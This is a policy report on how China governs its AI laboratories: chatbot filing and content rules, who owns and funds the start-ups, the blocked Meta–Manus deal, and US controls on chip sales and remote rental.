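Companies control what a chatbot says at several points. They filter the training data, then fine-tune the model on examples that staff have labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. Once the chatbot is running, keyword lists and classification models check what users type and what the model writes. A refusal often closes the conversation, which makes it harder for the user to try another approach to the same subject. The keyword lists and classifiers run separately from the model, so a person who downloads open weights gets the effects of the fine-tuning but not those checks.

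Under the standard, companies update the keywords weekly and the question banks monthly. They employ people to monitor the service and follow changes in national policy, and they suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. Users must be able to opt out of having their conversations used for training, within four clicks if the option is in a menu. The app or its product page must show the name of the underlying model and its filing number, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

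These duties also apply to models that run on the phone. etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) lists three such services, from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun, that completed the filing in September. For these models, the standard requires a keyword filter on the device, which updates whenever the phone is online, and a log of safety events that the phone can upload.

When a company makes an "important" update to a model, the standard requires it to repeat its internal safety assessment. The standard does not define "important", so companies largely decide for themselves which updates qualify. Bit Wise found signs that the CAC stays in contact with companies after launch, much as it does with social media platforms.

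The CAC also runs enforcement campaigns. In the first phase of one, it took action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to the July issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. At the end of August, the national and local lists together held fewer than 2,000 entries. Most of the 14,000 products had probably never gone through the filing procedure, unless the CAC separately counted many small bots on the same platforms.

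### Human-like services and the Cybersecurity Law

Interim measures on "human-like interactive" AI services came into force in July 2026. They apply to products such as companion chatbots, which imitate a person and can be habit-forming. The December 2025 draft, as The Star describes it, barred companies from designing products to replace social interaction. It also required them to build emotional profiles of users so they could intervene if someone showed signs of self-harm. Another provision would have allowed training only on government-approved information, much like the requirement that officials dropped from the general rules in 2023. Analysts told the newspaper that several provisions would be technically hard to meet.

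The CAC has brought human-like AI services into the filing system, and one was among the 133 services that completed the filing in September and October. The rules matter for frontier companies because MiniMax, which trains large models, also makes Xingye, a popular companion app. Under the rules, the CAC also regulates how chatbots affect their users, as well as forbidden speech.

The amended Cybersecurity Law adds less to the daily work of filing. Its general principles on AI give the CAC's rules firmer backing, because the legislature passed the law, while the Interim Measures are only a departmental regulation. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that the amendment also endorses using AI to defend networks. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) adds that the amendment widens the law's reach over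 conduct outside China. None of these accounts mentions a new test that models must pass before launch.

### What the registry shows

The number of filed services has quadrupled in less than two years. The table combines figures from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) and the CAC's notice.

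| End of | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In the first ten months of 2026, 497 services completed the national filing, more than in all of 2025. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was already struggling to keep up and was thinking of reserving thorough review for high-risk models. In September and October 2026, more than two services a day completed the filing. At that pace, each one seems unlikely to get a long examination, although provincial offices may have hired more people or outside testers.

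The number of entries differs from the number of companies or models, because one company can file several services and one entry can cover many models. Qian analysed more than 6,000 records up to November 2025 from this registry and a related one for algorithms that generate content. She found that developers rarely file again when they release a new version, and that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry. The registry therefore shows when a company entered the market but little about how its models have improved.

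It is more useful for showing who the developers are. Private companies have led in both developing and deploying models since 2023, and Qian sees no sign of this changing. State-owned companies play a smaller part. The IT group Inspur had seven models on the list, China Telecom five and China Mobile three. Public hospitals and state-controlled banks mostly used AI for narrow jobs such as answering customers' questions. A few universities and public laboratories build general-purpose models, but most public institutions on the list make specialised ones, such as Tongji University's CivilGPT for civil engineers.

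Five provincial-level regions, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, account for more than 80 percent of the entries. Beijing alone had over 200 filed models in January 2026, about 30 percent of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). This concentration is partly due to competition among local officials, who cite the number of filings as evidence of innovation. Dozens of cities pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (roughly $70,000 to $700,000) for each filing, and Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. These payments probably lead some companies to file products they would not otherwise have launched.

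### Control of development or control of content

Specialists disagree about how much power the filing system gives the state, and Bit Wise contrasts two of their views. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies now only had to register their security assessments with local offices and did not need a licence. Sheehan argued that officials had turned registration into something close to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. For chatbots open to the public, Sheehan's description fits Bit Wise's evidence better, because a company that has to keep retraining its model until an official is satisfied needs permission, even if the procedure is called registration.

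This permission matters greatly to companies that depend on Chinese consumers. Before listing in Hong Kong, Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, warned investors that regulators might not always find it compliant, and that non-compliance could have serious legal and financial consequences. Officials have also influenced how laboratories build models, because companies must start filtering data and fine-tuning for acceptable answers long before launch. Alibaba complained about this in an April 2024 article, asking regulators to relax controls on training data and shift more of the restrictions to output.

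But the state mostly uses the system to control what models say. Information control is a central goal of China's early AI rules, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content comes first in the officials' tests. CSET's translation of a draft companion standard, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, notes that the standard's idea of "safety" includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. In its *Digital Rights Report July 2026*, the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC) objects to building such political demands into AI systems.

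The national standard largely leaves out the dangers that people usually associate with frontier models. A technical document of February 2024, on which the standard is based, told developers to pay attention to whether models could deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons. The national standard omits that passage, and none of these abilities appears among its 31 risks. The AI Safety Governance Framework does address them, but it is not binding.

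The timing of the filing also limits the CAC's influence. By the time a company files, it has already chosen the model's size, bought or rented the chips and finished the training. It can use the model internally or offer it only abroad without filing in China. Once it has filed a chatbot, it can often replace the underlying model with a much stronger one under the same entry. The filing system thus lets the state block public chatbots in China and strongly influence their answers, but gives it little influence over how capable the next model will be.

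Zhang, Kodama and colleagues recommend that regulators build on the pre-launch assessment and its numerical pass marks by also requiring companies to test for catastrophic risks. The CAC would then need people who can judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, which takes different skills from checking its answers about Chinese history.

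## Who owns and funds the laboratories, and whether they can leave China

At most of China's leading AI start-ups, the founders decide how much to spend on a new model. Government bodies have invested in these start-ups, usually through funds that give them little say. The state has more power over a company's future through its regulators, who can stop the company from taking foreign money, moving abroad or selling itself to a foreign buyer.

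### Five start-ups and their shareholders

WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), the fullest account of who owns the laboratories, traces the shareholders of five start-ups through Chinese company records as they stood on 6 August. The table combines WireScreen's figures with later news about DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun.

| Company | Founders | Government bodies | Other large investors | Status |
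|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, 81.6% in August, 67.4% in November | 0.28% in August, through a national AI fund | Tencent, the battery maker CATL | Private, preparing to list in Shanghai |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, 51.8% | 18.1%, all through funds and partnerships | Alibaba, Tencent | Private, has filed to list in Hong Kong |
| StepFun | Current stakes unknown | Shanghai state investors, stakes unknown | Tencent | Private, Hong Kong listing reportedly paused |
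| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, 22.7% of shares but most of the votes | No figure given | Alibaba (12.6%), Tencent | Listed in Hong Kong |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Eight shareholders acting together, 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Tencent, Ant, Meituan | Listed in Hong Kong |

The percentages are not fully comparable because WireScreen's figures cover the whole group at MiniMax but only the Chinese company at the other start-ups. Most of the start-ups began with a holding company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, and an operating company beneath it in China. Foreign venture funds typically invested in the holding company, which files nothing in China. A foreign investor can therefore own a substantial share of a start-up without appearing in its Chinese records.

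The established technology groups are also financing their competitors. Tencent has invested in all five start-ups and Alibaba in three. HongShan, the former Chinese arm of the American venture firm Sequoia, has shares in four.

Company filings support WireScreen's figure for DeepSeek. They put Liang's stake at 81.65 percent in June and 67.4 percent in November, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). In between, DeepSeek issued new shares to an investment partnership, which now holds 17.265 percent of the company, as 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, reports. That accounts for almost all of the fall:

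81.65% × (1 − 0.17265) ≈ 67.6%

Liang therefore seems to have sold few of his own shares, if any.

The state's 0.28 percent stake in DeepSeek can also be checked against a stock exchange filing. Anhui Korrun, a Chinese luggage maker, disclosed that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265 percent of DeepSeek. That implies a valuation of about 351 billion yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. At that price, the national AI fund's investment of about 980 million yuan buys 0.28 percent.

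Moonshot's 18.1 percent is harder to confirm. WireScreen started with the 13 direct shareholders of Moonshot's Beijing company, none of them a government body, and traced each back to its own investors. It found 18 government bodies, led by the national pension fund with 7.4 percent and Shenzhen's finance bureau with 2.7 percent. WireScreen counts the stakes of state enterprises and government guidance funds separately and warns against adding the figures together.

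No public document states the 18.1 percent figure, and there is no prospectus to check it against because Moonshot filed its listing application confidentially. WireScreen lists the company under the name it had before it became a joint-stock company, a conversion that 聯合新聞網 reported in *月之暗面完成股份制改造 為上市鋪路*, so the share records may be older than August. The figure is a reasonable estimate of where some of the money came from, but a poor guide to who makes decisions at Moonshot, because a pension fund that invests through a private fund normally leaves the voting to the fund's manager.

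Some of Moonshot's founding shares are also in dispute. Yang's previous company, Recurrent AI, and some of its investors accuse him of moving the company's technology to Moonshot without permission and want compensation equal to 10.5 percent of Moonshot's initial shares. Lianhe Zaobao, citing an October Reuters report, says the case is in arbitration in Hong Kong. Yang has denied the allegations.

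### What a share in DeepSeek buys

Liang resisted outside investors for years, and his hedge fund, High-Flyer, funded DeepSeek instead. In March 2025 he turned several investors away because he feared their influence on the company, according to a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that Interfax-Ukraine relayed in *DeepSeek може випустити нову ШІ-модель у квітні, засновник не хоче продавати акції*. He was especially wary of state-linked money because ties to Beijing could make it harder to spread DeepSeek's models abroad.

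Competition changed Liang's mind, as DeepSeek needed more computing power and had to pay its staff better. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* lists researchers who had left for Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent. In June 2026 the company raised about 51 billion yuan, around 20 billion of it from Liang. A second round in the autumn reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan, although DeepSeek has not confirmed the amount.

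Liang kept control of DeepSeek by placing a partnership between the company and its investors. In the second round, 31 investors bought into a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan, which then bought the DeepSeek shares. Its managing partner, a company 99 percent owned by Liang, contributed only 0.0001 percent of the partnership's capital. The same company manages the first-round partnership, as 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*. Tencent reportedly invested about 10 billion yuan in each round and has no voting rights from either investment.

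The commercial investors in the first round also agreed not to sell for five years. In return they get financial information and first refusal in later rounds, according to Sun (2026). People close to the second round said DeepSeek vetted its investors, turned down at least one and would not negotiate its terms (杨, 2026, *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*). Some state investors stayed out because their own policies barred them from joining such a structure.

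The one exception is the national AI fund, which bought its shares directly, can vote and is free to sell. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* notes that The Information, an American technology publication, first reported this and that Reuters could not verify it. 郑's later article describes the voting arrangement the same way but gives no source.

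The fund's 0.28 percent stake in DeepSeek is too small to block any decision. Under Chinese company law, even the biggest decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's articles, need only a two-thirds majority, and Liang's own economic stake is above that before counting the partnerships he controls. CIW's conclusion that anyone doing business with DeepSeek is effectively dealing with both Liang and Beijing therefore goes too far if it rests on the shares. The fund probably gains more from its right as a direct shareholder to see accounts and the minutes of shareholders' meetings. CIW also says in its introduction that the fund has a seat, but the terms it goes on to describe include only votes and the freedom to sell.

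The investors have some influence through what Liang promised them. Fortune (2026) cites Bloomberg reports that he pledged to keep developing open-source models and that his managers told investors research would come before short-term revenue. But investors without votes have few ways to enforce these promises. A stock market listing could give investors more influence, because public shareholders would expect regular accounts and probably profits.

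### State money and its risks

State investors took a larger part in DeepSeek's second round, supplying 27 percent of the money, according to media reports that 刘 cites. That figure is plausible, because the stakes that 杨 lists for China Mobile, China Telecom, the investment banks CITIC Securities and CICC, and a fund linked to the state insurer China Life add up to about 25 percent of the partnership. But the partnership owns little more than a sixth of DeepSeek, so these investors together hold less than 5 percent of the company and have no votes.

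StepFun relies more on local government. Its investors in January 2026 included a Shanghai state fund, China Life and venture companies from two Shanghai districts, as 陳 reports in *中國版「xAI+特斯拉」來了？*. By May, the Hong Kong government's investment company had joined them, according to 鉅亨網's *刷新單輪融資紀錄 階躍星辰獲25億美元注資 或成港股大模型第三股*.

That support became a liability on 24 November, when the party's anti-corruption body announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai, who had promoted the city's technology start-ups. StepFun then paused its Hong Kong listing, as did Infinigence, which supplies computing power to AI developers. Lianhe Zaobao relays this from Reuters, which cited two unnamed sources. The sources also said that securities regulators were reviewing technology investments linked to Chen. Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics told Reuters that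 when an official is brought down for corruption, investigators look into all of that official's major projects. He called this an unavoidable risk of doing business in China.

Nobody in these reports has accused StepFun of wrongdoing. State money helped the company grow, but it also made its access to the stock market depend on one politician's career. DeepSeek, which took state money late and kept control, is less exposed to this kind of risk.

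### Party committees, special shares and foreign capital

Chinese company law also requires firms, including private ones, to let Communist Party organisations operate inside the company and to give them the means to do so. In state-owned enterprises, the party committee discusses major decisions before management takes them. A private company's committee has no such legal role, but it gives party officials a contact inside the firm and a way to pass on what they want. It is unclear how much these committees matter at the AI start-ups. WireScreen examined a February 2025 list of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI and counted seven party members, mostly officials and laboratory directors but including one chief executive.

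The state also uses special management shares, often called golden shares. A state-backed investor buys a tiny stake, typically 1 percent, in a company's Chinese subsidiary and receives disproportionate rights, such as a board seat or a veto over content. The practice grew out of the state's concern with news and video platforms. In 2021 one such investor took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed a director to it, but the arrangement doesn't cover the global group. The national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek looks similar because it is small and carries a vote, but nobody has reported a veto.

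Officials have more direct influence over foreign money. On 24 April 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the NDRC and other regulators had told several private technology firms to refuse American investment unless the government explicitly approved it. The report, relayed by 鉅亨網, described this as guidance and said regulators were considering a formal restriction. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* names Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance as companies that need such approval, and treats the policy as settled. "Guidance" is the safer description, since neither account cites a published rule. The United States also restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies.

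Regulators have also pressed start-ups to move their parent companies to China. StepFun dismantled its offshore structure in April, and Moonshot told shareholders in May that it would do the same, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by etnet. Two people told Reuters that Moonshot had to do so before filing to list in Hong Kong (The Straits Times, *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say*). Moonshot's existing dollar investors could stay because it planned to become a joint venture, a form open to foreign shareholders. After the change, a foreign buyer would no longer be able to take over Moonshot by purchasing a parent registered in the Cayman Islands.

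A company that needs permission to list has a strong reason to stay on good terms with its regulators. In October, Bloomberg cited a report by The Information that regulators had opened a data-security investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot, both of which were preparing to go public. The Bloomberg article, carried by The Straits Times as *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*, says the investigation's effect on Moonshot's listing was unclear.

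### Manus

Manus makes an AI agent for tasks such as market research and coding. It is not a frontier laboratory, but its case shows what can happen when a Chinese AI company tries to leave China.

The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect founded Manus in 2022, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. It launched its first product in March 2025 and soon afterwards raised $75 million in a round led by the American venture capital firm Benchmark. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc chặn vụ Meta mua lại startup AI Manus* dates the round to April, while China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) dates it to May. Manus then moved its headquarters to Singapore, where its parent company re-incorporated.

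Sources disagree about how much of Manus left China. China Money Network writes that the company closed its Chinese offices and laid off employees, and The Decoder writes that the core team went to Singapore. But IBTimes UK, citing the New York Times, reports that the development teams were in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the sale. Chinese officials call it "Singapore washing" when a company changes its registration to avoid scrutiny but keeps its engineers and technology in China.

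At the end of December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion. In January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese law on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment. The NDRC and the antitrust regulator also reviewed it. In March the authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country. That restriction applied to people in an open investigation, and doesn't show that AI researchers in general face a travel ban.

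On 27 April 2026 the NDRC prohibited the foreign investment in Manus and ordered the parties to cancel the deal, which had already closed. The NDRC's wording fits the security review of foreign investment, a procedure in place since 2021 whose office is at the NDRC. IBTimes UK attributes the NDRC's authority to a broader rule, that Chinese law treats technology developed in China by Chinese teams as a domestic asset wherever the parent company is registered. That probably overstates the law. Meta said the deal complied fully with applicable law.

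A person briefed on the NDRC's thinking told the Financial Times that a completed deal was hard to reverse, and saw the order mostly as a warning to other companies and as leverage before a summit between Xi and Trump. The companies reversed the deal anyway. *Meta faces $2 billion buyback as China orders reversal* (Mullick, 2026) reports that in June Manus's original investors were planning to buy it back for $2 billion. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that on 11 August Manus announced it would become independent again and that some users might lose data from after 29 December 2025. In China Daily, *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (Zhang, 2026) called the outcome a rare unwinding.

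Duncan Clark, who once advised Alibaba, told CNBC that founders would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China". This applies most clearly to companies that build their technology in China and move later. Beijing would have a much weaker claim if a founder left before starting the company, though the travel limits suggest that officials can also pressure individuals.

Reports differ on when China then introduced rules that restrict outbound investment and expand export controls. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, dates them to June 2026. Its *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), published on 9 July, treats them as already introduced, so any later date must refer to something else, such as when they took effect. The NDRC ordered the Manus deal undone in April, before the new rules, so it must have used older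 powers. The June rules gave officials further grounds to block similar deals. Such a sale could also need an export licence under Announcement 48, if the commerce ministry adopts that proposal.

### Would Beijing take over a laboratory?

If the state can undo a $2 billion sale without owning the company, it has less obvious reason to nationalise one. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues for watching who holds the weights, who may use the model, who approves its release and who has the final say in a dispute, rather than who owns the laboratory. In the United States, Anthropic's quarrel with the Department of War over military uses of its models raised the same question of control.

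Governments have many ways to control a company without seizing it. The mildest are advice and requests for information. Stronger measures start with compulsory tests or licences for releasing a model, followed by government access to the model itself, control over the company's chip supply, and forced partnerships with state enterprises or national laboratories. Direct orders to managers are harsher still, and formal expropriation is the most severe. China already uses several of the milder measures, including the advice on American capital and the filing requirement for public chatbots.

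The Cairo Review suggests five conditions under which Beijing might consider harder measures:

- One laboratory becomes indispensable and resists official guidance, especially on military, security or social matters.
- A model contributes to a serious cyberattack, a biological threat or large-scale political unrest.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, for instance over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power.
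- An American or allied laboratory reaches a dangerous level of capability while China still depends on private companies with other priorities.
- Chinese laboratories escape the state's control by using foreign data centres or foreign ownership structures.

Part of the fifth condition has already occurred. Start-ups had offshore parent companies, and Manus moved abroad altogether. In response, officials made companies restructure and undid a sale, but left the private owners in place. One year of events is limited evidence, but it fits the article's prediction that Beijing would use other measures before expropriation.

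The main argument against a takeover is that it might ruin the laboratory. Frontier research depends on a small number of people who can work elsewhere, and DeepSeek lost several such researchers even before it took outside money. A state-run laboratory could have more chips and still fall behind if its best researchers left or its managers spent their time reporting to officials. The strength of this argument depends on where the researchers could go. All the departures CIW lists were to other Chinese companies, so taking over one laboratory would probably send researchers to its competitors. If the state took over the whole industry and restricted travel, researchers would have fewer places to go, but the state could not make them work as well as before.

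The case for a state takeover depends on the limits of guidance. The state can stop a laboratory more easily than it can direct its research, and regulators may never learn about a dangerous result that managers want to keep quiet. Direct control would help more with both problems, at least if officials had enough technical staff to understand what they were taking over.

Some American analysts believe that China's private laboratories are effectively nationalised. The Cairo Review disagrees and says there is no evidence that they are deeply involved in China's military industry. That lack of evidence proves little, because military contracts are often secret. The ownership records are more informative. If Liang were only managing his company for the state, it would be odd for state investors to put in billions of yuan without getting votes, or to stay out because they could not accept his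 terms. His independence is still limited, because he needs official approval for the Shanghai listing that would let those investors sell their shares.

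## Who decides how much computing power the laboratories get

Chinese laboratories can rarely decide on their own how many advanced chips they get. The US government controls what they can buy from Nvidia, the American company whose chips most developers prefer for training. Chinese officials can also discourage them from buying the chips that Washington allows. Many Chinese companies have therefore rented chips in data centres abroad, mostly in South-East Asia. On 16 November 2026 the US government issued a rule to restrict that as well.

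### Why a frontier model needs so many chips

Analysts often measure computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. One H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used in training. Developers get perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, because the chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

training time ≈ training compute ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

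Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 2,000 H100s could do in about seven weeks. Kimi K3.1 Pro is much larger, with 104 billion active parameters. Assuming Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is not a published figure, it needed about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would take the same 2,000 chips nine months, or 10,000 chips about eight weeks. Training a model on the scale Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 would take those 10,000 chips four years. These figures exclude the experiments and failed runs that come before the final training run.

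Serving a model to users also takes many chips. Even compressed to four bits per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro fills 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot would need 18 H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, to hold one copy, plus room for the conversations in progress. A popular chatbot runs many copies at once, so a laboratory that is short of chips has to choose between training its next model and serving its customers.

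### What Nvidia may sell to China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The main measure of a chip is its total processing performance, or TPP, which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,800. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting Chinas Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* gives the limit set in 2023 as 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. A firm with its headquarters in China also needs a licence for chips it installs outside the country.

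In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security moved a class of chips that includes Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review of export licences (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The H200 has the H100's processor and more memory. The conditions, published in the Federal Register (2026), limit a product's shipments to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. They also require the buyer to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

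By 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China. American licences therefore don't reliably show how many chips a laboratory has.

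The Chinese government can also hold up chip sales. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents the H200 could not enter the country. Later that month, it reported that the government had approved a first batch for a few large internet companies. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. If they are right, a shipment needs the consent of both the American and Chinese governments, and either can refuse without giving a reason.

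### Renting chips abroad

Renting chips seemed to avoid the export restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer receives the results of a calculation while the chip stays where it is, so a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could pay a Malaysian data centre for time on one.

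By January 2025 ByteDance was one of the largest customers of Oracle's and Google's cloud services, according to Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. He said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad made up about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026. Because these chips sit in larger clusters, the estimated share rises to a third, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, for computing power suitable for training the most advanced models. The newsletter calls its figures illustrative, and in April it had put the overall share at more than a third, so it is sensible to allow a wide margin of error. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly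 of OpenAI, suggesting that four Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled.

Three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94 percent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Identifying the tenants involves some guesswork. ChinaTalk infers that ByteDance is the "global technology company" that provides 69 percent of the revenue of DayOne, which runs the two largest sites.

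In July 2026 the White House made two accusations against Moonshot, one about servers in Thailand and one about distillation. The legal weight of the first depends on how Moonshot got the computing power. If it rented the servers, it could cite the BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014. If it owned the chips, or someone bought them on its behalf, the licensing rules for companies headquartered in China would have applied. The chip rules do not govern distillation, which involves copying the answers of another company's stronger model, but a laboratory with too few chips has the most to gain from it. Several leading Chinese laboratories have denied that their progress depends on distillation.

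### The rule of 16 November 2026

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a Chinese company. The requirement covers any firm whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials will decide on applications case by case.

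"Significant" means more than 12 million units of TPP in aggregate, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. An earlier passage of the export regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, calculates an aggregate by adding up the TPP of every chip:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

ChinaTalk gives the same number, and The Vanguard USA (2026) repeats TechCrunch's figure of about 750 H100s or H200s. A customer would reach the threshold with around 330 of Nvidia's B200s, Blackwell chips that each have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000.

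This is a low limit. At the pace assumed above, 760 H100s would need about four months to train DeepSeek's V3, a model from 2024, and two years to train a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The limit would still allow a university group or a small company to rent enough for ordinary work. The threshold applies across "linked data centers" that share work or copy data between them, so a customer cannot avoid it just by dividing a large order among neighbouring buildings.

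The rule also covers chips already abroad. An operator that later begins serving a Chinese customer above the threshold needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original sale. Operators that were doing so before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The rule also extends to customers who train or provide models for Chinese firms, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, so a Chinese company cannot easily avoid it by using an intermediary. If a data centre will not say who its customers are, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

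BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

### How much the rule could change

ChinaTalk estimates how long the rule would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of frontier computing power. For every 10 percent of China's rented capacity that the rule stops, the delay at the end of 2028 grows by a little more than a month. The six-month delay in the article's title is therefore based on the rule stopping roughly half of that capacity. The delay in Chinese AI models could be shorter, because laboratories can also catch up through distillation and better methods.

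The number could shrink in several ways. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that people see. ByteDance needs a lot of computing power for these systems, and an inspector would find it hard to tell from outside whether a cluster in Johor is ranking videos or training a chatbot. ChinaTalk also notes that the rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese firm could still rent computing power in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects officials to close that gap.

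American lawyers have raised a more basic objection, that BIS may lack the power to regulate rentals. BIS had supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to do so. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule seems to claim those powers without the bill. BIS also maintains that large rentals to Chinese companies have been unlawful since October 2023, when it restricted exports "for an entity" headquartered in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks BIS for discovering a prohibition that nobody had noticed. A court may not accept BIS's claim, but if it does, past rentals could be unlawful, including Moonshot's if it rented in Thailand.

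Enforcement depends on officials who disagree with each other. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the remote-access rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS must still process the licences. On 23 November it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company suspected of helping to supply restricted chips to China. On the same day, Nvidia's board reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned in a scandal connected with Megaspeed. Lau and colleagues report that Donald Trump had lobbied the directors himself.

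Some companies have already responded to the new policy or the pressure that preceded it. According to ChinaTalk, in early November Oracle called off a deal to rent Tencent 100,000 chips, reportedly for five years, because American officials were uneasy about it. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without a decision. ChinaTalk estimates that those chips would have roughly doubled China's rented pool. Host countries also have a say. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

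### Beijing's pressure on buyers

Chinese officials have tried to reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, usually through advice rather than published rules. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, contained back doors, which Nvidia denied. That September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying another Nvidia model, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November 2025 Reuters reported guidance that new data centres with state funding should use only domestic chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign ones.

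A private company with its own data centre has more freedom than a state-funded project, but it still has reason to heed officials because it needs their goodwill for filings, listings and foreign investment. Officials apply pressure case by case, so they can relax it when laboratories fall behind, as they seem to have done with the first H200s.

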